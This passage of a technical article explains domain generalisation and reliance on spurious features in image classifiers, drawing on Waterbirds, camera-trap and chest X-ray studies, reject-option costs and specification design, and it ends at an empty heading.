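# Domain generalisation and robustness to spurious features in deployed machine-learning classifiers

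## How a classifier comes to rely on the background

Domain generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to stay accurate on data from sources that supplied none of its training examples. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Developers collect inputs labelled with their correct classes, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's parameters to make its answers match the labels. The classifier can learn any pattern that helps it match them, including patterns that hold only in the sources of the training examples. For instance, most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. It may then misclassify a cow photographed on a beach.

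This is a practical problem because people often use a classifier outside the setting its data came from. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that fail at hospitals other than the one that provided their data.

### Training, domains and features

To train a classifier f, developers choose a loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong the answer f(x) is when the correct label is y. The risk of f is its expected loss over the distribution that inputs and labels come from. Developers cannot compute the risk, because they hold only n examples, so they minimise the average loss on those:

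(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a classifier. It assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they do, and if there are enough examples for how flexible the classifier is, a low average loss in training means a low average loss on future inputs. This reasoning does not apply to other distributions.

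A domain is a source or setting of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of image. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every domain of interest, such as the shape of a bird. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in every domain of interest. The standard example is the background of a photograph. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) express the same idea in terms of time, calling a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Under either definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on what the classifier is for, so the marsh in the background may be a good clue if the camera will never leave that marsh.

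### Cows on beaches and animals at new cameras

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. The other two photographs showed cows at the seaside. For one, the top five labels described water, beach and the absence of people, but no animal. For the other, the closest label to "cow" was "mammal".

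Three pictures are too few to establish a pattern, so Beery and colleagues also built a controlled test from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the frame. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken at those ten on other days and on images from nine new locations. The network misclassified 19.06% of animal images at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference.

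It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to scenery. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than double. Cropping does not remove differences in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, which also vary between locations. Researchers still use the images to test how classifiers handle geographical change, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

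### The Waterbirds dataset

Studying the background on its own requires images in which only the background varies. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made such a set in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut each bird out of the photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds, which come with an outline of each bird, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of scene photographs. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) "waterbird", and every other species "landbird". The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

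In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Class and background together define four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 images in the validation set and 5,794 in the test set. Unlike the training set, these sets have half of each class on land and half on water, so that there are enough unusual pairs to measure accuracy on them.

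Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on this set by ERM until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it classified least well, was 60.0%. The average can stay high despite such errors because small groups have little effect on it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

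In a shorter run, with a single pass through the training data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. A rule that used only the background would score 95% and 0%. The network therefore seems to start close to a background-only rule and learn the exceptions later, partly by memorising them, since worst-group accuracy after full training reached 100% on the training images but only 60.0% on new ones.

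In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) showed land and water scenes with no birds to classifiers trained on versions of Waterbirds. On average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird".

Waterbirds has faults. Its pictures are collages, and *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds are labelled "waterbird" because species names are similar, and that some of the background images are unsuitable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species are mislabelled. Some of the errors behind the 60.0% may therefore come from wrong labels. A corrected version exists, but scores on the two versions are not comparable, so a reader needs to know which one a Waterbirds figure refers to.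 The dataset is still a common first test of reliance on backgrounds, and was used recently in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

### Why the best predictor follows the background

A small calculation shows why more data or a better optimiser may not stop a classifier from relying on the background.

Suppose that half the birds are waterbirds, and that a classifier can extract two clues from each image, the background and the bird's visible shape. The background matches the label 95% of the time. The shape matches it 90% of the time, since some birds are distant, blurred or half hidden. Suppose also that the clues are independent given the label, so a misleading background makes a misleading shape neither more nor less likely.

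Such clues are easiest to combine as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because log-odds from independent clues add up. The background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 towards the class it indicates, and the shape contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. When the clues agree, the total is 5.14 and the classifier should be 99.4% sure. When they conflict, the log-odds favour the class indicated by the background by about 0.75, a probability of 68%. The best possible predictor from these two clues therefore always chooses the class the background indicates, and the shape affects only how sure it is.

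In a new domain, the background matches the label only 10% of the time, while the shape is as reliable as before.

| Background matches label | Shape matches label | Share of training domain | Share of new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 85.5% | 9% |
| yes | no | 9.5% | 1% |
| no | yes | 4.5% | 81% |
| no | no | 0.5% | 9% |

The predictor that was best in training is right in the top two rows, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. A classifier that used only the shape is right in the first and third rows, so its accuracy is 90% in both domains. More training data from the old domain would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities, as if the developer had infinitely many examples.

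Reading the shape more accurately would help. If the classifier's shape clue were right 97% of the time, it would contribute 3.48, the classifier would follow the shape whenever it conflicted with the background, and accuracy in the new domain would be 97%. The influence of a spurious feature therefore depends on how accurately the classifier reads the core feature as well as on the strength of the spurious correlation.

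Real networks roughly match the arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues built a task, Colored MNIST, from images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. The digit's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, slightly better than the 10% that a rule using only colour would score. The same kind of network scored 73.0% at test when given the images in grey.

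### What changes and what does not

A mallard in front of bamboo is still a mallard, and anyone who sees the whole photograph will say so. The correct label given the whole image is the same in both domains. The label given the background alone is not: a water scene indicated a waterbird 95% of the time in training and 10% of the time afterwards. A classifier that has in effect reduced the image to its background has kept the part whose meaning changes. (The same is true, less severely, of the two clues together. With a shape clue that errs one time in ten, the right bet in a conflict does differ between the domains. It is only the full image that settles the label.)

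ERM can fail to learn the relation between the full image and the label even when that relation holds in every domain. A classifier that fitted the relation exactly would be right everywhere, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that ERM has a good chance of success where people label images by looking at the pixels, because the relation is then often stable. They make an exception for labels that come from elsewhere, such as an X-ray image labelled with the result of a biopsy. Even when people label from the pixels, success depends on having enough data, including data that cover the unusual combinations, and fifty-six waterbirds on land cover little of the possible variation. Many different rules fit a finite training set, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that training favours the simplest, which is often the spurious one because a large patch of green is easier to detect than the outline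 of a cow.

Experimental evidence also suggests that a classifier can come to rely more on a spurious feature simply because the feature agrees with the label more often than not. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a control dataset in which each image occurs once with a spurious feature that agrees with its label and once with one that disagrees. The experimental dataset repeats some of these points so that agreement becomes more common. The repetition adds no new information about the task, and the core feature is easy to learn in both datasets. Even so, a network trained with gradient descent, the usual optimisation procedure, relied more on the spurious feature when the data were skewed.

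### Why an ordinary test set misses the fault

Developers normally check a classifier on a held-out test set, a random part of the data kept out of training. Such a set has the same correlations as the training data. In the two-clue example, the background rule would score 95% on this set and the shape rule 90%, so a developer who chose between them by these scores would wrongly release the background rule.

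One could in principle examine the unusual images separately if somebody has recorded the backgrounds, but there will be few such images. A random test set of 1,199 images with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. If the correlation between bird type and background were perfect, it would contain none.

Arjovsky and colleagues trace the problem to shuffling the data. Data usually arrive in batches from different places, times or people, and the differences between batches show which correlations are stable. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the correlation between cows and grass varies between countries. Pooling and shuffling the pictures removes that evidence. In wildlife monitoring, for example, *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) reports that most earlier systems for labelling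 camera-trap images used the same camera locations for training and testing, so their reported accuracies did not show how well they would work at a new camera.

### Domain generalisation as a worst-case requirement

The two-clue example suggests what to ask for instead of low average loss on the training data. Let E be the set of all domains of interest, of which the developer has data from only a few, and let Rᵉ(f) be the risk of classifier f in domain e. Arjovsky and colleagues define the goal as the classifier with the smallest value of

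max over e in E of Rᵉ(f),

that is, the lowest risk in whichever domain is worst for it. Count each wrong answer as a loss of 1, and let E contain every domain where the background agrees with the label between 10% and 95% of the time. The background rule then has a worst-case risk of 0.90 and the shape rule one of 0.10. On the training domain alone the figures are 0.05 and 0.10, and the ranking is reversed.

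The worst case is a demanding standard that not everyone accepts. The older formulation averages the risk over domains, treating each new domain as a random draw from a distribution. Recent theory, such as *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026), still takes this approach. The choice matters when bad domains are rare. If every domain resembles either the training domain or the reversed one, the background rule has the better average as long as fewer than about one domain in 17 is reversed. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise in which the developer chooses a probability α and minimises the level of risk that the classifier does not exceed in a share α of domains. With 3% of domains reversed, α = 0.95 still selects the background rule, but α = 0.98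 selects the shape rule. For a developer who has to answer for the classifier at each hospital or camera, the worst case seems the better starting point, though the choice of classifier then depends on which domains are included in E.

Eastwood and colleagues note that, with data from only some of the domains, the worst-case problem is impossible to solve unless one restricts how domains may differ. If both shapes and backgrounds could come to indicate the opposite label, no classifier would be reliable in every domain. The bird example restricts this by assuming that shape stays 90% reliable everywhere.

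Domain generalisation differs from domain adaptation, in which the developer has data from the new domain during training, usually without labels. Even unlabelled data can be very informative. In the two-clue example, the background and the shape conflict in 14% of training images and in 82% of images from the new domain, so a developer with unlabelled images from the new domain could see that something had changed without labelling any of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz keep the two problems apart for this reason. In domain generalisation, the developer has no data from the new domain until the classifier is in use there, and has to assume in advance which regularities will still hold.

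### Inputs that belong to no class

A covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves their correct labels unchanged, such as a new background behind the same birds. A real change of domain can bring other changes too. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) compares the Waterbirds training data with a target set of different composition and finds a probable label shift as well, which is a difference in class proportions.

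Semantic shift occurs when a classifier receives inputs that belong to none of its classes. Ming and colleagues give the example of a boat on a lake, shown to a classifier trained only to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. A classifier that relies on the background may label the boat a waterbird with high confidence. The usual remedy is to add a detector that scores each input and rejects those whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Developers typically set the threshold so that a large share of familiar inputs, such as 95%, passes.

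Such a detector should refuse the boat and accept every valid input, however unusual its background. An input is valid if it belongs to a known class and carries enough information for a label. This distinction is easy to lose because the field uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in different ways. The term literally describes any input drawn from a distribution other than the training one. Ming and colleagues reserve it for inputs whose class is not on the list, which a system should refuse, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it for familiar classes in unseen domains, which a system should classify correctly.

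## Stating what the classifier must tolerate and what it may refuse

A requirement has to name the inputs it covers, because researchers disagree about what "out-of-distribution" means. If the requirement is only to "handle out-of-distribution inputs", one team could build a classifier that labels a mallard in front of bamboo, another could build one that refuses to, and both could claim to have met it.

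### The parts of a requirement

A requirement starts with the list of classes, which also determines what counts as a new class. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into "COVID-19" and "no COVID-19". A patient with tuberculosis belongs to "no COVID-19", and the classifier must label the image correctly. If the classes are "COVID-19" and "healthy", the same patient belongs to neither, and the system should refuse to classify the image.

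The developer then lists the changes that leave the label intact, such as a new background, camera or hospital, and the changes that make the image impossible to label, such as darkness or a branch that hides the bird. Some changes need a limit because they could go on either list. For example, a gull is recognisable in light fog but not in thick fog. One workable limit is to let the system refuse a photograph if most of a panel of experts, seeing only that photograph, decline to label it. Whether a refusal is acceptable then depends on the information in the image, and a developer cannot excuse an error by saying that the classifier often mislabels such images.

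Finally, the requirement sets a minimum selective accuracy and a minimum coverage for each group. It needs both because the share of a group that receives a correct answer is the product of the two. The ordinary classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified 60.0% of its worst group correctly. A perfect detector that refused exactly its errors would raise that group's selective accuracy to 100% but reduce its coverage to 60%. A minimum for overall coverage would not prevent this, because on data with the training set's group proportions, a system could refuse every waterbird on land and still answer 98.8% of inputs.

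### Why the data cannot supply the list

The list of harmless changes cannot be learned from the training data, for reasons D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. These predictors may rely on different features and so behave differently in a new domain, but the pipeline provides no basis for choosing between them.

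In the previous section's two-clue example, the background rule and the shape rule had different held-out scores, although the wrong rule scored higher. If both clues instead always matched the label in training, both rules would score 100%, and the choice between them might depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that initialise the network.

D'Amour and colleagues call a failure "structural" when, as in the original example, a predictor that relies on the right features cannot reach the best held-out score. In an underspecified failure, such a predictor can reach that score, but the data don't contain enough information to single it out. A developer can tell the two apart by training several times with different random seeds, because structural failures should look alike in every run while underspecified ones vary. D'Amour and colleagues report this variation in image recognition,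 medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

If the pipeline is underspecified, the developer can require the classifier to use the right features without necessarily losing any held-out accuracy, but if the conflict is structural, that requirement lowers accuracy. In the two-clue example, the loss is five points in the training domain.

A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the ink carried real information, and the best predictor on that data had to use it. But the network was meant to help make the diagnosis, before anyone would have drawn the ink. More photographs from the same source would not reveal this, because it is a fact about how a clinic works.

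D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating explicitly how a classifier should behave, in terms that a test could show to be false, and describe three types of test. A stratified test compares accuracy between groups within an ordinary test set. A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as data from another instrument. A contrastive test changes one thing in an individual input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. "The classifier shall be robust" fails as a requirement because no result from these tests would contradict it.

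### When the background may count as evidence

Forbidding a classifier to use the background can waste useful information. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) call a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every domain, and unstable otherwise. They point out that an unstable feature can still be very informative within one domain. At a camera where the background matches the label 98% of the time, a classifier that uses only the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time is eight percentage points less accurate than one that uses only the background.

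The difficulty is to know how the background behaves at a new camera without labelled images from it. Their solution is to use the predictions from the stable feature as provisional labels and correct for the errors in them. The two-clue example shows how this works. Let b be the unknown share of images in which the background matches the label. The shape matches it 90% of the time, so the two clues agree with each other in a share

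a = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

of images. The developer can count a without any labels and solve for b = (a − 0.1)/0.8. In the training domain the clues agree on 86% of images, which gives b = 95%. In the new domain they agree on 18%, which gives b = 10%. Both are correct. A developer who had treated the shape predictions as true labels would have taken b to be 18%.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that, with enough unlabelled data, a procedure of this kind reaches the best possible classifier for the new domain. In principle the stable feature need only be slightly better than chance, but a weak one would require a great deal of data, because the divisor (0.8 here) approaches zero as the feature weakens, which magnifies any error in the count.

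The proof also assumes that the two clues are independent given the label within each domain. Fog that hides both the bird and the lake would break this assumption. The method needs a batch of images from the new domain, which makes it a form of domain adaptation. A requirement can therefore allow the background as evidence when the system will stay in one setting, or when the developer will re-estimate how the background relates to the label at each site. If a classifier must work from its first image at an unseen site, it is safer to exclude the background.

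### Five photographs

The remaining question is what the detector should do. Consider a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds that receives five photographs:

- a gull on the sea, which the classifier labels correctly
- a gull in a bamboo forest, which it also labels correctly
- a puffin in a bamboo forest, which it labels "landbird"
- a bird at dusk, too dark for anyone to identify
- a boat on a lake

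Almost everyone would answer the gull on the sea and refuse the boat. Researchers disagree about the other three.

### Accepting every input of a known class

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that a detector should respond to semantic shift and tolerate covariate shift. They divide test inputs into four groups: inputs like the training data, covariate-shifted inputs of known classes, and two groups of inputs from new classes, one harder to tell from the training data than the other. The detector should accept the first two groups and refuse the other two. Their main reason is that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data. A benchmark that rewards a detector for refusing unfamiliar styles works against that aim. They also propose SEM, a detection score designed to ignore style.

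In their medical benchmark, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from 4,944 chest X-rays in a Spanish image bank, and then receives X-rays from two other sources, including Hannover Medical School. A classifier that refused those images because they came from another hospital would be useless there. However, the benchmark is a limited test of the whole system. All 375 images from the two other sources are positive cases, so it cannot test whether the classifier would recognise an uninfected patient in Hannover. The more difficult new-class images are bone X-rays and CT scans, which look much less like chest X-rays than many of the images a hospital might submit by mistake.

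On this view, the system should give an answer for both birds in the bamboo forest. It will mislabel the puffin, and the remedy is to train a better classifier. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *COOkeD*, arguing that the classifier should be able to classify covariate-shifted inputs. That is a reasonable training goal, but a hospital or a wildlife survey has to use the classifier it has, which may not be able to classify them. The bird at dusk is a harder case for this position. It belongs to a known class and only its appearance has changed, so under a literal reading of the definition, the system should answer.

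### Refusing shifted inputs

Other researchers count covariate-shifted inputs among those to refuse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) scores detectors by how well they separate ordinary pictures from those in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contain corrupted and restyled pictures of familiar classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use the same two collections as pictures to accept. A detector with a perfect score in the first study would therefore refuse every picture from these collections that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want classified. Readers comparing detection scores need to check whether each study counts such pictures as inputs to accept or to refuse.

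The usual argument for refusal is that accuracy tends to fall under covariate shift. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) attribute this argument to Generalized ODIN, an earlier detection method. They treat semantic shift as the main target but make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical imaging, where they expect a model to answer only for inputs from exactly the training distribution. Taken literally, this would exclude every hospital that supplied no training data. A regulator might want such a restriction but would not need a detector to enforce it, since each hospital knows where its images come from.

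Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a better argument, which concerns changes that no record of the hospital or scanner would reveal. They trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign skin lesions using 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts, and tested them on images with ink. Accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on clean images, and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

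They argue that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed, because the change hides or distorts the visual evidence even though the patient still belongs to one of the classes. The classifier may then be confident without good reason. In their view, the system should refuse such an image even when its answer is right, because a doctor can't trust a lucky answer. This argument is convincing for the bird at dusk. They also acknowledge that shifts range from harmless to disabling, with no agreed boundary between the two.

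The accuracy figures give weaker support for refusing every inked image. If a classifier were right on 85% of clean images and 65% of those with purple ink, refusing the purple-inked images would discard almost two correct answers for each error avoided. Part of the drop may also have causes other than the ink, since doctors tend to mark suspicious lesions and the inked images could be harder cases whatever the ink's colour. A developer could also add inked images to the training set, though Anthony and colleagues argue that privacy and the difficulty of acquiring images make it impractical to cover every artefact in medicine.

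A system that refuses all shifted inputs would refuse both birds in the forest. It would avoid the error on the puffin but also lose the correct answer on the gull.

### Refusing what the model gets wrong

Another approach is to consider only whether the classifier gets an input right, regardless of where the input comes from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that developers should judge a runtime monitor, a component that discards unsafe predictions during use, by how well it discards incorrect predictions. They call the inputs that the classifier gets wrong "out of model scope". Their experiments indicate that comparing monitors on out-of-distribution detection can fail to identify the one that catches the most errors. Averly and Chao took a similar, model-specific view in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023).

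This standard is attractive because nobody has to decide how unusual an input must be to count as out-of-distribution. It also covers errors on ordinary inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains examples that the classifier gets wrong. Conversely, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a model may generalise well to some out-of-distribution inputs, so distance from the training data is at best a rough guide to error. By this standard, the system should classify the gull in the forest and refuse the puffin, which seems right in both cases.

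The standard gives an odd result for the bird at dusk, because it requires the system to answer if the classifier's guess happens to be correct. No monitor could meet this standard consistently. With two classes, a monitor that refused exactly the wrong answers could be turned into a perfect classifier by reversing every answer it refused, and no classifier can be perfect on photographs that do not determine the label.

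This standard is also a problem as a requirement because the inputs to refuse depend on the trained model, so a developer cannot specify them before training. A classifier that fails on most waterbirds on land would pass as long as its monitor refused them. The standard is useful for grading monitors, but somebody still has to set the minimum coverage.

| Photograph | Accept known classes | Refuse shifted inputs | Refuse the model's errors |
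|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on the sea, labelled correctly | answer | answer | answer |
| Gull in the forest, labelled correctly | answer | refuse | answer |
| Puffin in the forest, labelled wrongly | answer | refuse | refuse |
| Bird too dark to identify | answer, read literally | refuse | answer if the guess is right |
| Boat on a lake | refuse | refuse | refuse |

### Weighing an error against a refusal

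Some of these disagreements disappear once the developer puts a cost on each outcome. Let a wrong answer cost C and a refusal cost R, and let a correct answer cost nothing. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer to input x is wrong. Answering x costs e(x) × C on average, and refusing it costs R. Refusal is cheaper when e(x) × C > R, that is, when

e(x) > R/C.

Under Chow's rule, a classifier should refuse an input when the expected harm from answering exceeds the harm from refusing. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970. If a person needs two minutes to label a refused photograph by hand and ten minutes to find and correct an error, the system should refuse whenever the probability of error exceeds 20%.

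The same calculation covers new classes. If an input has probability q of belonging to no listed class, and the classifier errs with probability e on inputs that do belong to one, the total probability of error is q + (1 − q)e. For the boat this is close to 100%, so the system should refuse it whenever a refusal does less harm than an error. For the bird at dusk it is about 50%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the system should refuse even if its guess would have been right. The rule agrees with Anthony and colleagues on this point.

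Whether the system should classify the photographs of birds in the forest depends on how accurate the classifier is on them. If it is right on 60% of them, its error probability is 40% and the system should refuse them. If better training raises its accuracy to 90%, the system should answer. The disagreement over whether to accept or refuse covariate-shifted inputs is therefore largely about how accurate classifiers can be, which experiments can determine for a given classifier and kind of shift.

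The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows e(x) in a new domain. A classifier's own estimate comes from the training data and depends on the correlations there. The two-clue classifier, which follows the background, estimates its probability of error at 0.6% when the clues agree and 32% when they conflict. With a threshold of 20%, it answers only when they agree. A classifier that uses only the shape estimates an error of 10% everywhere, so it never refuses.

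| Classifier | Coverage, training domain | Selective accuracy, training domain | Coverage, new domain | Selective accuracy, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both clues, refuses conflicts | 86% | 99.4% | 18% | 50% |
| Uses only the shape | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

In the training domain, refusing seems to work very well. In the new domain, the system refuses 82% of inputs and is right on half of the others, though its estimated reliability on them is still 99.4%. The refusals are justified for this classifier, since it would have been wrong on 81 of every 82 refused images. But the shape-only classifier is right on those same 81, so whether a refusal takes away a correct answer depends on whether we mean the classifier in use or the one the developer could have trained.

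Chow's rule applies to a fixed classifier, so it does not help a developer decide whether to improve that classifier. It also minimises the average loss, which it can do while refusing nearly every patient at one small hospital, so minimum coverage for each group has to be a separate condition. The loss from a refusal can also vary. If a new scanner causes a thousand refusals in a day, the people who handle them may fall behind.

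Different errors can also have different losses. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 20, a false alarm 2 and a refusal 1, and let p be the probability of disease. The expected loss is 20p for answering "no disease" and 2(1 − p) for answering "disease". The system should therefore answer "no disease" when p is below 5%, answer "disease" when p is above 50%, and refuse in between. A single threshold on the probability of error cannot produce both cutoffs.

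### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. Possible means include backup or fail-safe plans. The date from which these duties apply depends on the kind of system, and providers can check it in the current consolidated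 text.

Neither article sets a numerical minimum or settles whether a system should answer an input with an unusual background. But the emphasis on intended purpose and setting means a provider has to describe both, and that description supplies most of what the two lists of changes need. A provider who declares accuracy only on answered inputs should also declare coverage, because otherwise a hospital cannot tell how many patients the accuracy figure leaves out.

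Aviation has a more developed way to describe the setting, called the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions that engineers design a system to handle, such as certain kinds of weather, light and runway. It helps with unusual backgrounds because the engineers decide in advance whether, say, a snow-covered runway belongs to the domain. If it does, the system has to work there even if the training images contained little snow.

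*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that distinguishes three things to monitor while such systems operate: the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal description of the scene. Input monitoring checks whether the input plausibly belongs to the operational design domain. For the internal description, the paper proposes discarding a prediction if the features on which the model normally relies are absent, even if the model's confidence is high. It calls such inputs "out of model scope", a term Guérin and colleagues use for inputs that the model gets wrong. The two definitions can classify the same input differently, because a model may be right by luck when the features are absent and wrong when they are present. The paper's definition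 suits the bird at dusk better, provided that developers can identify the relevant features reliably.

### A specification for a chest X-ray classifier

The X-ray models in the experiments of Anthony and colleagues separate patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from patients with no findings, using images without pacemakers or other support devices. This design is sensible for an experiment, but a hospital specification based on it would leave out patients who have pneumonia and a normal heart, and all patients with pacemakers. The specification below includes both groups. Its figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set them with its radiologists.

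| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort frontal chest X-rays of adults before a radiologist reads them. A radiologist reads refused images without the classifier's answer. |
| Domains | Every hospital in the network, including those that join after training. Fixed and portable machines from any manufacturer. |
| Classes | "Heart enlarged" and "heart not enlarged". A patient with another disease and a normal heart belongs to "not enlarged". Two radiologists set the reference label, and a third decides if they disagree. They allow for the larger appearance of the heart on images taken from front to back. |
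| Changes to tolerate | Hospital, machine, exposure within the diagnostic range, pacemakers, tubes, text markers, and lung disease that leaves the outline of the heart visible. |
| Permitted evidence | The anatomy of the chest. The answer may not depend on the hospital, the machine, text markers or the presence of a device. |
| Inputs the system may refuse | Images that two of three radiologists decline to label, for example because fluid hides the outline of the heart. |
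| Inputs the system must refuse | X-rays of children, side views, other parts of the body, CT scans and files that are not medical images. It must refuse at least 99% of a test set of these. |
| Costs | Missed enlarged heart 20, false alarm 2, refusal 1. The system refuses when the probability of an enlarged heart lies between 5% and 50%. |
| Groups | Each combination of class, hospital, type of machine, and device present or absent. |
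| Minimum selective accuracy | 95% in every group with enlarged hearts, 85% in every group without. |
| Minimum coverage | 90% of valid inputs in every group. |
| Stratified test | Accuracy and coverage for each group. To show 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, a group needs 59 answered images without an error, or 93 with one. |
| Shifted test | The same measurements at hospitals that supplied no training data. |
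| Contrastive test | Add or remove a pacemaker or a text marker by image editing. The answer must stay the same, and the system must not start to refuse. |

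## Finding the spurious features a classifier uses

Under the X-ray specification, the classifier must not use the hospital, the machine or the presence of a pacemaker as evidence. An auditor has to check this by studying the trained classifier's behaviour, because nobody can tell which features an ordinary image network uses by looking at its millions of parameters. It makes sense to test suspected features first, since those tests take little work and are fairly easy to interpret, and then to search for features nobody has thought of.

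### Breaking errors down by a suspected feature

In a stratified test, the auditor records the suspected feature for every test image and measures accuracy separately for each group. Sagawa and colleagues did this on Waterbirds and found that accuracy was high on average but low in the worst group. The test shows which groups have the most errors, but not what causes them. In real photographs, for instance, waterbirds on land might also be further from the camera, so distance rather than background could explain the errors.

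In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, so 50% is chance.

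A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 93.1% on new images from the two combined, 80.5% on Mount Sinai's images alone and 73.3% on the NIH's alone. The pooled score can be higher than both because it also includes pairs of images from different hospitals. The pneumonia rates imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH. So in roughly 73% of pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH, and a rule based only on the hospital would rank all of these correctly. If ties count as half, this rule should score about 86%, and Zech and colleagues measured 86.1%. To score 93.1% overall despite its modest scores within each hospital, the network must have ranked about 98% of those cross-hospital pairs correctly.

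The 93.1% figure was misleading. In Indiana, which supplied no training data, the network scored 81.5%. Networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone scored 72.5% and 75.6% there, so pooling the data did not clearly do harm. All three Indiana figures are uncertain, though, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

### A feature the network could use and one it does use

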